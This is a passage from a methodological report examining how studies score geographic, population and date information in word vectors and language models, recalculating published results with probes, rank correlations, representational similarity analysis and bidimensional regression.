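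### Half the error, or 3,400 kilometres

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) reported an average error of 2,500 to 5,000 km and concluded that the language models they tested encoded only "limited" geographic information, a much more negative conclusion than Gurnee and Tegmark reached two years later. The models were two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus GPT-2, all very small by current standards, with Word2Vec for comparison. The test covered 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and 249 countries and territories. For the language models, they put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers.

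They also trained every probe on shuffled targets, so that Rome might get the coordinates of Lima, and repeated this ten times. The average error of these control probes shows how far off a probe is when the vectors carry no information about its targets. Their main score, probe error reduction, is

error reduction = 1 − (error of the probe / error of the control).

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the control, and 1 means it makes no errors. Coordinate scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 for cities and from 0.35 to 0.58 for countries.

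This ratio uses plain distances and R² uses squared ones. If the control simply guesses the average location, and the mean error shrinks in step with the root mean squared error, then

R² ≈ 1 − (1 − error reduction)².

Halving the error therefore corresponds to an R² of 0.75, and the range for cities corresponds to about 0.59 to 0.89 (own calculation). The linear probe on Word2Vec misses cities by 3,447 km on average, and its control misses by 6,870 km. This result can be described favourably as halving the error or, using the conversion, as explaining three quarters of the variance. It looks much worse when described as an average error of about the distance from Rome to Tehran.

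The conversion probably gives too high an R², because a few very large misses keep squared errors high even when the mean error falls. Barenholtz got an R² of only about 0.56 for Word2Vec on the larger set of world places, though that set also includes many obscure ones. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that Liétard and colleagues found little because their largest model had only 345 million parameters. Model size surely matters, but some of the difference between "limited" and "world model" comes from whether results are reported in kilometres or as R².

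The control can also distort the ratio, as the results for cities show.

| Representation | Linear probe: mean error (km) | Linear probe: error reduction | Small network: mean error (km) | Small network: error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 0.50 | 2,612 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 0.45 | 4,195 | 0.48 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 0.56 | 3,315 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 0.36 | 4,613 | 0.42 |
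| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 0.40 | 4,278 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 0.47 | 3,876 | 0.52 |

For all five language models, the small neural network makes larger errors than the linear probe but scores better because its controls have larger errors too, about 8,000 km against 6,900 km. A flexible network trained on shuffled targets fits the noise and scatters its predictions, while a penalised linear probe predicts closer to the average location. Measured against 6,900 km, the network's score for BERT would drop from 0.48 to 0.39, below the linear probe's 0.45 (own calculation). Liétard and colleagues also compute the ratio for populations from squared errors, so a population score of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.5, not the 0.75 it would correspond to with unsquared errors. They report both kinds of score in one table.

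### What proximity error measures

An error of the same number of kilometres spans many more places on the American East Coast than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark added the proximity error. For the Canary Islands, this is the share of all test places whose predicted points lie closer to the islands' true location than the islands' own predicted point does, so a lower score is better.

For world places, Llama-2-7B scores 0.071 when averaged over countries, which gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States. With roughly 7,900 test places, that means about 560 other places land closer to the true spot than the right one does (own calculation). Llama-2-70B also scores 0.071, although its R² is higher, at 0.91 against 0.88. The larger model does look better when the scores are averaged over types of place instead, leaving out the towns and cities that make up most of the dataset, with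 0.113 against 0.120 for the smaller model.

Proximity error also doesn't show how large a miss is. Suppose a probe ranked people's deaths in the right order but dated them all between 800 and 1200. Someone who died in 2000 would be dated to 1200, 800 years too early, but the proximity error would be a perfect 0 because no other prediction was closer to 2000. Taken literally, the definition would also give a perfect score to a probe that returned the same point for every name, since no prediction would be closer than any other.

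The score also depends on which other names are in the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data contain many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. Each station in the test set adds a prediction that can be closer to a British town than the town's own prediction is. A 100 km error therefore worsens the score more in Yorkshire than in Chad, partly because English Wikipedia has so many articles about British railway stations.

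## How do extreme values raise the score for populations, sizes and dates?

R² and Pearson's correlation use squares or products of distances from the average, so a few extreme items can account for most of the variance. A predictor that gets those few roughly right then scores well, even if it predicts the others poorly. Populations and dates can include such extremes, which make a distribution heavy-tailed. New York has nine times the average population of 50 large American cities, and some of the historical figures died two thousand years before most of the others. Latitudes cannot exceed 90 degrees, so a list of them has no extreme values that could dominate a score.

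### Newspapers and the size of fifty cities

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) print all their data in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, which makes it a good example. They counted how often 50 large US cities appeared in samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, and correlated the counts with the cities' populations, without using vectors or a probe. The correlation was 0.85 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.84 for the *New York Times* and 0.61 for the *Los Angeles Times*, and they concluded that people write more about bigger cities.

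New York, with 7.3 million people against an average of 811,000, accounts for 70% of the squared deviation in population. Los Angeles accounts for 12%, Chicago for 6%, and the other 47 cities together for 12%. A predictor that puts the three largest cities 20% too low and gives all 47 others the same population, 574,000, still has an R² of 0.88. A predictor that gets the 47 exactly right but predicts the overall average for the three largest has an R² of 0.12 (own calculations).

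The first column of the table reproduces the published correlations, the second gives the correlations without New York, and the third gives the rank correlation. The second and third columns were calculated for this report from the printed counts.

| Newspaper | Correlation, all 50 cities | Correlation without New York | Rank correlation, all 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
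| *New York Times* | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

For the *Wall Street Journal*, the shared variance falls from 72% to 20%. A variable that is 1 for New York and 0 for every other city correlates with population at 0.846, almost the same as the 0.847 for the newspaper's mention counts (own calculation). On this scale, counting every mention of 50 cities predicts population about as well as knowing only which city is New York.

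The two newspapers with the higher correlations are also published in New York. The *Los Angeles Times* mentions Los Angeles about half as often as New York, and the *Wall Street Journal* less than a sixth as often. So the gap between 0.85 and 0.61 may have more to do with where the reporters work than with how well each paper reflects city sizes. Some mentions of "New York" may also refer to the state or the New York Stock Exchange.

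Extreme items can also lower a correlation. Washington has 607,000 people but gets more mentions in the *Wall Street Journal* than any city except New York, and Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't separate the city from the state. The newspaper's correlation rises to 0.92 without Washington and is 0.69 without both Washington and New York (own calculations). The result therefore ranges from 0.45 to 0.92, depending on how two of the fifty cities are treated.

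In regression, the usual measure of this kind of influence is leverage. For a straight line fitted to n items it is

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the item's value on the predictor, here the number of mentions, and x̄ is the average. It measures how far the line's prediction for an item moves when that item's own target changes. New York has a leverage of 0.74, against an average of 0.04. If the census had found another million people there, the line would have predicted about 740,000 more. The line rises by about 2,500 people per mention with New York and by 1,360 without it. Its typical error over all 50 cities is 584,000 people, which is more than the entire population of 30 of them. It puts Washington at 3.2 million (own calculations).

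Leverage strictly refers to extreme values of the predictor, and New York is extreme on both variables. When a probe's training set includes New York, the city strongly influences the fitted weights. If New York is in the test set, it dominates the score, and the probe has to predict a value that may lie outside the training range. Two random splits of the same list can therefore give very different results.

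Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to guess the populations. They report a correlation of 0.51 for the students and conclude that the two New York newspapers did significantly better. But the students' average guesses, which they also print, correlate with the true populations at about 0.78. The mistake that lowered this correlation most was thinking Los Angeles larger than New York. Without New York, the students reach 0.83, against 0.45 for the *Wall Street Journal* (own calculations), so they knew much more about the other 49 cities than the published comparison suggests.

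### Scores that keep only the order

Spearman's rank correlation replaces every value by its position in the list and then correlates the positions. If no two items tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. New York is now one place above Los Angeles, whether it has 3.8 million more inhabitants or a hundred. For the *Wall Street Journal* ρ is 0.60 with New York and 0.57 without it, so no single city matters much.

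Pairwise order accuracy is easier to picture. It is the share of all possible pairs of items that the predictions put in the right order. Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, and predictions from the *Wall Street Journal* counts order about 71% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing (own calculation). Without ties, Kendall's tau, which Feuerstein and colleagues use, is twice this accuracy minus one, or about 0.42 here.

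Comparing tau with Pearson's r is a quick way to check whether extreme values raise r. When both variables follow a joint normal distribution, r equals sin(π × tau / 2). A tau of 0.42 would then correspond to an r of about 0.61, but the published r is 0.85. For the well-known places that Feuerstein and colleagues ordered by latitude, tau is 0.62 and r is 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the formula gives (own calculations). This second comparison gives no sign that the correlation depends on a few places, as expected for latitude, which is bounded.

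Neither score depends on the size of the gaps between values. A predictor that gave the 50 cities populations of 1 to 50, in the right order, would score a perfect 1. Pairwise accuracy also weights all pairs equally. Seattle and El Paso differ by only 917 people in the data, but putting them in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking Las Vegas above New York. When most items have similar values, much of the score depends on differences too small to matter.

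Rank correlations also depend on the sample's spread. Feuerstein and colleagues tested their method on newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, dividing the period into windows of different lengths. Longer windows consistently gave better rank correlations. They attribute this to a clearer signal when the dates are further apart. Some improvement is bound to occur, because the same error in days puts fewer pairs of articles in the wrong order when the dates are more spread out. A rank correlation for one year of news is therefore not comparable with one for five years, and the same is true of R².

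### What a logarithm changes

The other common remedy is to predict the logarithm of the target. On a base-10 log scale, a city of a million is at 6 and a city of ten million is at 7, and each doubling of population adds 0.30. Taking logs reduces New York's share of the squared deviation from 70% to 29%. With both population and mentions on a log scale, the *Wall Street Journal* correlation is 0.65 for all 50 cities and 0.57 without New York (own calculations), consistent with the rank correlation.

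Taking the logarithm also changes what the researcher claims. Squared error on the raw scale depends on how many people a prediction misses by, so predicting New York's population 10% too low is a worse mistake than predicting Las Vegas's three and a half times too high. On the log scale an error is a ratio, and the Las Vegas mistake is far worse. The raw scale suits someone planning hospital beds for the whole country. For testing whether a text representation distinguishes small towns from large cities, the log scale seems better to me than either the raw scale or the ranks, since it still penalizes a prediction that is off by a factor of ten.

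An R² on logs converts into a typical error factor, just as an ordinary R² converts into a typical error in years or kilometres. For these 50 cities, always guessing the average log population is typically off by a factor of 1.9, and a line based on the *Wall Street Journal* counts reduces this to about 1.65 (own calculation). The correlation of 0.65 therefore brings only a modest gain, and estimated head counts are still imprecise. An error of a factor of 1.65 would put New York anywhere from 4.4 to 12 million.

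Taking logarithms can create new extremes at the bottom of the scale. The *Wall Street Journal* sample mentions Virginia Beach twice and New York 2,403 times. On a log scale, Virginia Beach accounts for 13% of the squared deviation, nearly as much as New York's 15% (own calculation). Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so researchers have to drop cities with no mentions, places below sea level and years BC, or shift the scale, and the choice can affect the result.

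### The oldest fifth of the timeline

Years of death have a long tail in the other direction, toward early dates. Gurnee and Tegmark included at most 350 famous people per decade, and few decades before the Middle Ages have that many. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of roughly equal size. The oldest block covers 2,085 years, from 935 BC to AD 1150, while the others cover between 206 and 234 years each, so the oldest has about 33 people per decade and the later ones about 340.

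The four later blocks run from 1151 to 2021. If deaths are spread evenly over that period, which the cap makes nearly true, their SD is about 250 years. The SD for all figures is at least 450 years, judging by the values for those with and without an entity vector. The oldest fifth must then account for between 60% and 70% of the squared deviation (own calculation).

The Llama-2-7B probe reaches an R² of 0.78 on these people, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 210 years. If errors were that large in every period, R² for people who died after 1150 would be about 0.3. This is a low estimate, because the probe is probably more accurate on recent figures. Half of all its predictions are within 95 years, and normally distributed errors with that median would have a root mean square of 141 years. With errors of that size, R² after 1150 would be about 0.7 (own calculations).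 The true value could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A separate score for the later period would show where it lies, and the difference matters for any claim that the model has a timeline of modern history.

These scores use raw calendar years, without logs or ranks, so ancient figures dominate because their dates are far from the rest. Ranking the dates would make ancient figures hardly count, because there are few of them. A 100-year error around 1700 moves a person past some 3,400 others, but in the oldest block it moves them past only about 330 on average (own calculation). Neither weighting is obviously right for history, so reporting both would help.

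Feuerstein and colleagues score dates by rank alone. For the State of the Union addresses, with three pairs of early and late speeches as seeds for the axis, tau is 0.79 for the embedding model voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002, meaning that about 90% and 80% of pairs of speeches are in the right order. Tau is 0.87 and 0.72 for Republican presidents' speeches alone, and 0.71 and 0.80 for Democrats'. Each party has only about sixteen speeches in the period, too few to conclude much about which model does better on which party's speeches.

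The speeches are spread at roughly one a year, so their dates have no tail, and ranking them loses little information but also gives little protection against extreme values. The high-density news data share the advantage of having no tail. A test of how well such an axis orders people or events over three thousand years would be the most informative about extremes, but that result is missing.

### Populations in word vectors and language models

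Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted hundreds of facts about countries from Word2Vec vectors, including population, income and founding year. They rescaled each attribute linearly so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, without taking logs. If a population of 1.3 billion becomes 1, Germany's 80 million becomes 0.06 and the Netherlands' 17 million becomes 0.01, so a model trained on that scale is penalized little for confusing the two.

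They scored the predictions by rank. For each test country, they counted how many places the predicted value was from the true one in the list of all countries. They then took the median and divided it by the length of the list, so a perfect score is 0. The vectors' population predictions scored 0.25 and guessing the mean scored 0.42, so the vectors appear to do much better.

But the mean is a poor guess for a heavy-tailed attribute. A few very large values pull it far above the typical country's value, which puts it near the top of the ranking. Always guessing the median country's value would score about 0.25, because half of all countries lie within a quarter of the list from the middle (own calculation, assuming the test countries are spread evenly over the list). By this measure, the vectors do no better on population than this constant guess. Location, at 0.07, and national income per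 head, at 0.11, are much better than 0.25, while total national income, at 0.22, is only slightly better. Founding dates score 0.46, worse than guessing the mean, but only 61 countries have one.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of income to what people write about. People write about whether a country is rich much more than about the size of its whole economy, so only the first is reflected in the words around its name. This is plausible, but the linear scale could also explain the difference, since totals have much longer tails than figures per head. Training the same model on log population would help to distinguish these explanations. Gupta and colleagues did check for outliers elsewhere, by repeating a comparison of distances between places with Spearman's coefficient.

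Liétard and colleagues trained probes on population counts, again without ranking them. For cities, the squared error was between 40% and 71% lower than with shuffled targets. For countries, a linear probe's error ranged from 37% lower to 24% higher, with the worst result coming from Word2Vec. The best came from GPT-2, which had the largest error of all the models but an even larger one with shuffled targets. Only two of the 249 countries, China and India, have more than a billion inhabitants, so a score can easily depend on how a probe handles them. Liétard and colleagues describe the errors as hundreds of millions of people, which is more than the population of most countries.

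They also conclude from the results that population is easier to learn than location because it is a single number. However, their location scores use plain distance. When these are converted to squared error, as in the previous section, the small network scores higher on location than on population for cities with all six models (own calculation). The conversion probably overstates the location scores somewhat, but the results still give the claim little support.

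Some studies of size avoid the problem by choosing a target other than physical measurements. Grand and colleagues (2022), whom Barenholtz cites, projected word vectors onto a line between words of opposite meaning and compared the results with human ratings of size. Because a rating scale has a maximum, a whale can't dominate the score as it would if size were measured in kilograms. The comparison therefore tests whether word vectors recover people's judgments of size, not the measured sizes of things.

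In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used a different target. They asked Llama-2-13B for numbers, such as the population of a town, and trained a readout to predict the model's own answers from its activations, even when those answers were wrong. The readout used a regression that finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the answers. R² was at least 0.79 for population, birth year, death year, latitude and longitude, and 0.43 for elevation. By their definition, the score is calculated on the stated quantities themselves, so the population figure is open to the same doubt as the newspaper correlations. They also sampled only well-known entities, from the top tenth by Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length, which excludes most small places.

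Next they pushed the activations along these directions and measured the effect as the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the number the model then gave. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, the property with the lowest R², but only 0.65 for population.

One of their examples shows that a rank correlation ignores how far the answers move. Without any push, the model gives the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, as 40,000. A moderate push raises the answer to 1.3 billion and a stronger one to 7.5 billion, roughly the past populations of China and the world. The rank correlation for Zittau is still 0.98 because the answers never move in the wrong direction.

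The pushes also affected properties they were not aimed at. In Llama-2-13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, it was 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this is expected because people born later also die later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general direction from small to large for many properties, and convert it into years or inhabitants depending on the question. If so, a readout could rank cities fairly well by size without using anything specific to population.

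## What do similarity matrices and fitted maps measure?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brain activity with models, works with distances alone and, unlike a probe, fits no weights.

The researcher first computes the distance between every two vectors, often one minus their cosine, and enters the results in a square table with one row and one column per place. A second table holds the distances on the ground. Each table has zeros on its diagonal and lists every distance twice, so only the entries above the diagonal count. For n places there are n(n − 1)/2 of them. The score is the correlation between the two lists of entries, usually a rank correlation. To test it, the researcher shuffles the place names in one table many times and recomputes the score after each shuffle. With K shuffles,

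p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

Suppose four places lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and a model's representations encode only whether each place belongs to the pair at 0 and 1 or the pair at 10 and 11. The distance between two places' representations is 0 if they are in the same pair and 1 otherwise.

| Places | True distance | Model's distance |
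|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 and 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 and 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns correlate at 0.99 (Pearson) or 0.85 (Spearman), although the model has no information about the order within a pair. A model that swapped 0 and 1 but got every other position right would score slightly lower, at 0.98 (own calculations).

### Why 1,225 pairs are not 1,225 observations

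Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each city appears in 49 of them. Honolulu is far from every other large American city, so a representation that gives Honolulu an unusual vector gets 49 entries roughly right. If the pairs were treated as independent, any correlation above 0.056 would count as significant, whereas the threshold for 50 independent items is about 0.28 (own calculation). Shuffling the city names accounts for this dependence because it moves all 49 of a city's distances together.

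The p-value from such a test measures how often a random ordering of the places would match at least as well, not how good the match is. In the toy case, 8 of the 24 possible orderings keep the pairs together and give the same score, so p is one third despite a correlation of 0.99. With thousands of places, even a tiny correlation can be significant, as it can for a probe.

Shuffling all the names also tests only whether the two tables are related at all, so a model that represents only each city's continent can pass. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that grouped samples need restricted shuffles, for example only within groups. In the toy case, swapping names only within pairs gives 0.99 every time, so p is 1, and the test correctly gives no evidence that the model represents the order within pairs.

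### Laying one map over another

Older studies turned the table of distances into a map before scoring it. Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, which builds a vector of 300 numbers for each word from the paragraphs it appears in. They computed the cosines between the vectors for their 50 city names, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities as points on a flat map so that the distances between them matched the table as closely as possible. Rotating, flipping or enlarging the map doesn't change the fit.

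Bidimensional regression then lays the sheet over the real map. If x and y are a city's position on the sheet, the simplest version predicts

longitude = a₁ + b₁x − b₂y
latitude = a₂ + b₂x + b₁y.

The two a's shift the sheet, and the two b's rotate and resize it. An "affine" version uses six numbers instead of four, so it can also stretch the two axes separately, slant them or flip the sheet. The fit accounts for some share of the cities' total squared distance from their common centre, and the score r is the square root of that share.

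Louwerse and Zwaan got an r of 0.53 from the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.28 from the *New York Times* and 0.43 from the *Los Angeles Times*. These maps reduce the typical error by 15%, 4% and 10%, compared with putting every city at the centre. Even unrelated maps give an r above zero, because the fit always finds some overlap. For 50 cities, the r expected by chance is about 0.14 when the fit adjusts four numbers and 0.20 when it adjusts six (own calculations), so the *New York Times* result is not far above chance.

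The correlation expected by chance rises quickly as samples get smaller. Louwerse and Zwaan report that cities with more mentions are easier to locate. For the *Wall Street Journal*, they cite an r of 0.49 for the 40 least mentioned cities and 0.66 for the five most mentioned. With five cities, two unrelated maps have an r of about 0.5 (own calculation), so this comparison is very weak evidence that more mentions help.

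They also had their 28 students mark the cities on a blank sheet. The average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, but the bidimensional r was only 0.56. The students' correlations on the separate axes were significantly higher than those for all three newspapers, but none of the differences in bidimensional r was significant. The choice of measure therefore affects whether the drawings suggest that people know more geography than newspaper statistics contain.

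The drop is larger than expected. An affine fit could predict each true coordinate from the matching drawn axis and would score at least 0.81, so Louwerse and Zwaan must have used a stricter fit. If the fit used a single scale for both axes, wrong proportions in the students' maps would lower r, but they would lower it to 0.56 only if the maps were almost twice as tall as they were wide. If the software also flipped one axis, maps 1.7 times as wide as they were tall would be enough (own calculations, assuming each drawn axis is unrelated to the other true coordinate). Either way, the low score probably reflects the fit more than what the students knew.

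### Where the later gains came from

Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, used the same newspapers and cities and reported correlations above 0.6 for all three newspapers. They varied document length, the amount of text and the number of dimensions, and kept the settings that scored best on the 50 cities. Changing the minimum document length moved the average r between 0.24 and 0.66. They also used the affine fit, which would have raised the older scores on at least two of the three newspapers (own calculation from the published axis correlations), so some of the improvement may come from the change in scoring.

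Next they gave the procedure the true locations of 49 cities and used the text only to place the fiftieth, repeating this for each city. The best average r rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, but the average no longer depended much on the settings, staying between 0.63 and 0.68 for every minimum document length.

Scoring this kind of prediction with a fitted map can give a perfect score to a method that doesn't use the text at all. Suppose a method always puts the missing city at the average position of the other 49. Leaving out a western city moves the average slightly east, and the same happens in every other direction. The 50 guesses therefore form a copy of the true map, rotated by 180 degrees and 49 times too small. Bidimensional regression rotates and enlarges the copy to match the true map, which gives a score of 1 (own calculation). Recchia and Louwerse's guesses probably vary far too much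 for this to explain their result, but reporting the distance error in kilometres would rule it out.

Recchia and Louwerse's highest scores, 0.78 to 0.91, came from a third method. For each of the 50 cities, they searched a trillion-word web collection to find which of 1,283 other American places with known coordinates appeared near the city's name most often, relative to how common the names were. After discarding outliers, they averaged the coordinates of the k most strongly associated places, trying every k from 1 to 20. They warn that the extra text and locations make these scores incomparable with their earlier ones.

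The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, however, because Louwerse and Zwaan had already used the same web collection without supplying any locations and got an r of 0.32. The rise to between 0.78 and 0.91 therefore comes from the 1,283 true locations, the correction for common names and the choice of k. The third method is close to a probe in its use of true coordinates.

### Maps without a fit, and maps of invented countries

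Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, found a way to recover directions without fitting a map. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, they took fastText vectors and computed

text latitude = cosine(city, "North") − cosine(city, "South"),

with East and West for longitude. Real latitude explained 24% of the variance in text latitude, and real longitude 10% of the variance in text longitude. They describe this as retrieving positions "with high confidence", which sounds odd next to such numbers.

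But the percentages understate the match, because the variance includes differences between languages, which have nothing to do with where a capital lies. When text coordinates are averaged over the eight languages, their correlation with the true coordinates is about 0.78 for latitude and about 0.66 for longitude (own calculation from the published test statistics, assuming every capital has a vector in every language). The map of these 25 famous cities is fairly good if the languages are averaged first, and poor otherwise.

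Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, tested what such maps depend on. They invented maps of 20 cities and generated 10,000 statements about each map, such as "A is north of B". In some texts every pair of cities appeared equally often, and in others nearby pairs appeared more often. They then used four standard methods, including GloVe and latent semantic analysis, to produce maps from these texts for bidimensional regression.

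When nearby cities appeared together more often, 23 of the 24 maps scored between 0.67 and 1.00. When all pairs were equally frequent, only two of the 24 maps were significant, although half of those texts stated the direction between every two cities. The standard methods mostly recovered how often cities were mentioned together and captured little of what the sentences said. A method that stores each statement and compares cities through their relations to third cities scored at least 0.83 on every text, which shows that the texts did contain the information.

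Both significant maps scored 0.77 and showed a country whose cities form two clusters. Avery and colleagues print one of these maps and call it "only a rough approximation", because even the two clusters are not well separated. The highest of the other 22 scores was 0.47, and the chance level for 20 cities is about 0.32 (own calculation).

### Colours, countries and clusters

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied RSA to a similar question about colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the true distances from CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. In an existing survey, 51 people had named 330 colour chips. The researchers assigned each of the 18 most common colour words the average position of the chips given that name. They then compared the 153 distances between these positions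 with the distances between the words' vectors. They put every word in the same 366 sentences so that differences in context could not affect the result.

They also fitted a linear map from vectors to colours and subtracted the variance explained when the colours were shuffled. The RSA scores in the table are Kendall's tau.

| Representation | RSA, best layer | RSA, average over layers | Linear map, best layer |
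|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | one vector only | 0.72 |
| Counts of nearby words | 0.17 | one vector only | 0.71 |

A tau of 0.24 means that the vectors order two distances correctly in about 62% of comparisons. The relation is modest but real, since all RSA scores became non-significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. On RSA, fastText equals ELECTRA's best layer and beats the average layer of both language models, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than simple statistics do.

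They also looked at why some colours scored well. In both spaces, violet is near purple, lavender and pink and far from aqua, olive and black. As in the toy case, the two spaces shared these clusters, but the order of the colours within them did not consistently match.

Liétard and colleagues made a simpler comparison, between the average cosine for cities in the same country and the average for cities in different countries. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much smaller the distance (one minus the cosine) is within a country than between countries.

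| Representation | Same country | Different countries | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 36% |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 26% |
| BERT, large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 34% |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 27% |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 14% |

The gap in cosine is 0.27 for Word2Vec and 0.12 for the large BERT, but the relative reduction is almost the same for both. Language models' vectors tend to share a large common component, which pushes every cosine towards 1 and so narrows the gap. This component doesn't affect the relative reduction if the vectors have similar lengths. The published cosines for GPT-2 and the large RoBERTa are too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Because of rounding, the large RoBERTa's reduction could be anything from zero to about a quarter.

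Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, applied RSA to 100 countries. For each country, they ranked the others by distance on the globe and by distance in a language model's activations, then computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average was between 0.20 and 0.21 for each of three ways of measuring distance between activations. In their introduction, they describe a "high correlation". The numbers better fit the description in their results section, where they report that the correlation was significant for 5 of 20 countries and call the findings "not highly robust or conclusive".

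An average of row scores is also a different statistic from the correlation over the whole table, so Chen and colleagues' 0.21, which is a row average, is not directly comparable with a full-table score. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses both statistics and notes that the rows are not independent, since they share the same items.

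Chen and colleagues then trained probes, some to minimise great-circle distance and others to minimise squared error in degrees. On a map of cities in China, Japan, the United States and Britain, the great-circle probe separated the four countries, whereas the squared-error probe mixed up Chinese and Japanese cities. They see this as stronger evidence for an internal model of space. But both probes read the same model's activations, so the better map reflects a better probe. Separating four countries also requires no knowledge of where a city lies within its country, and each input named the city's province or state.

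### Width, layers and dominant features

Some similarity scores are high even for unrelated vectors. Gröger and colleagues show this for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares inner products instead of distances. If two unrelated models each represent 50 cities as random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the CKA between the models is about 0.99. The CKA between one such model and the cities' true coordinates is about 0.2 (own calculations, assuming independent entries with equal variance). The chance level rises with the length of the vectors and falls with the number of items, so a model with longer vectors can score higher without containing any more geographic information.

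Gröger and colleagues count RSA among the measures that width can affect. Width can change how far chance RSA scores scatter around zero, but it can't raise their average, which is exactly zero over all shuffles because a shuffle is equally likely to move any pair of places to any other pair (own derivation).

Picking the layer with the highest score raises RSA results. The highest of 24 independent chance scores is on average almost two standard deviations above zero, about the threshold for a single score to be significant (own calculation). The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Still, Abdou and colleagues' highest score, 0.33 for RoBERTa, came from colour words without any sentence around them, and the average over layers in that setup was near zero.

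In an early example of the same problem, Louwerse and Zwaan searched the 300 dimensions of their vectors for the ones that correlated best with latitude and longitude, and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.49. With 50 cities, the best of 300 dimensions unrelated to location would reach a correlation of roughly 0.4 (own calculation). Louwerse and Zwaan called the approach undesirable because nobody could know in advance which dimension to pick.

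Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the items, repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of the best layer, and find the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86, which others had taken as a sign that models converge on one picture of the world. After calibration the correlation was 0.45. A measure that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share kept its correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level is only about 0.01 here and doesn't depend on width.

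These comparisons are between models and do not test maps. But counting shared neighbours would suit places well, because the score rises when a model places nearby towns close to Lyon, with no extra credit for placing Tokyo far away.

RSA can also give too low a score. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. It learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. RSA rated the network as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

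Location could easily be like the hard feature, since a city's vector also reflects its size, language, wealth and football clubs. Suppose location makes up 5% of the variance, and ten unrelated properties share the rest equally. A linear probe could then recover every coordinate perfectly, while the squared distances between vectors would correlate with the true squared distances at only 0.12 (own calculation, assuming normally distributed properties). So a tau of 0.2 for countries is compatible with vectors that encode location very precisely or encode little more than the continent.

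*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) measures how this affects significance tests. In data on how people judge objects, the dimensions with the most variance are broad categories such as food and animals, and those with the least are details such as being fluffy or orange. RSA's ability to detect a dimension drops sharply as its variance falls. The paper's alternative separates the dimensions before testing them and detects them across the whole range of variance. Another check, from *Extremely coarse learning objectives*, is to rebuild the activations from the few directions in which they vary most, then add more directions and see how the RSA score changes. If the score with two or three directions is already as high as with all of them, broad categories are probably responsible.

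### The case for leaving out the readout

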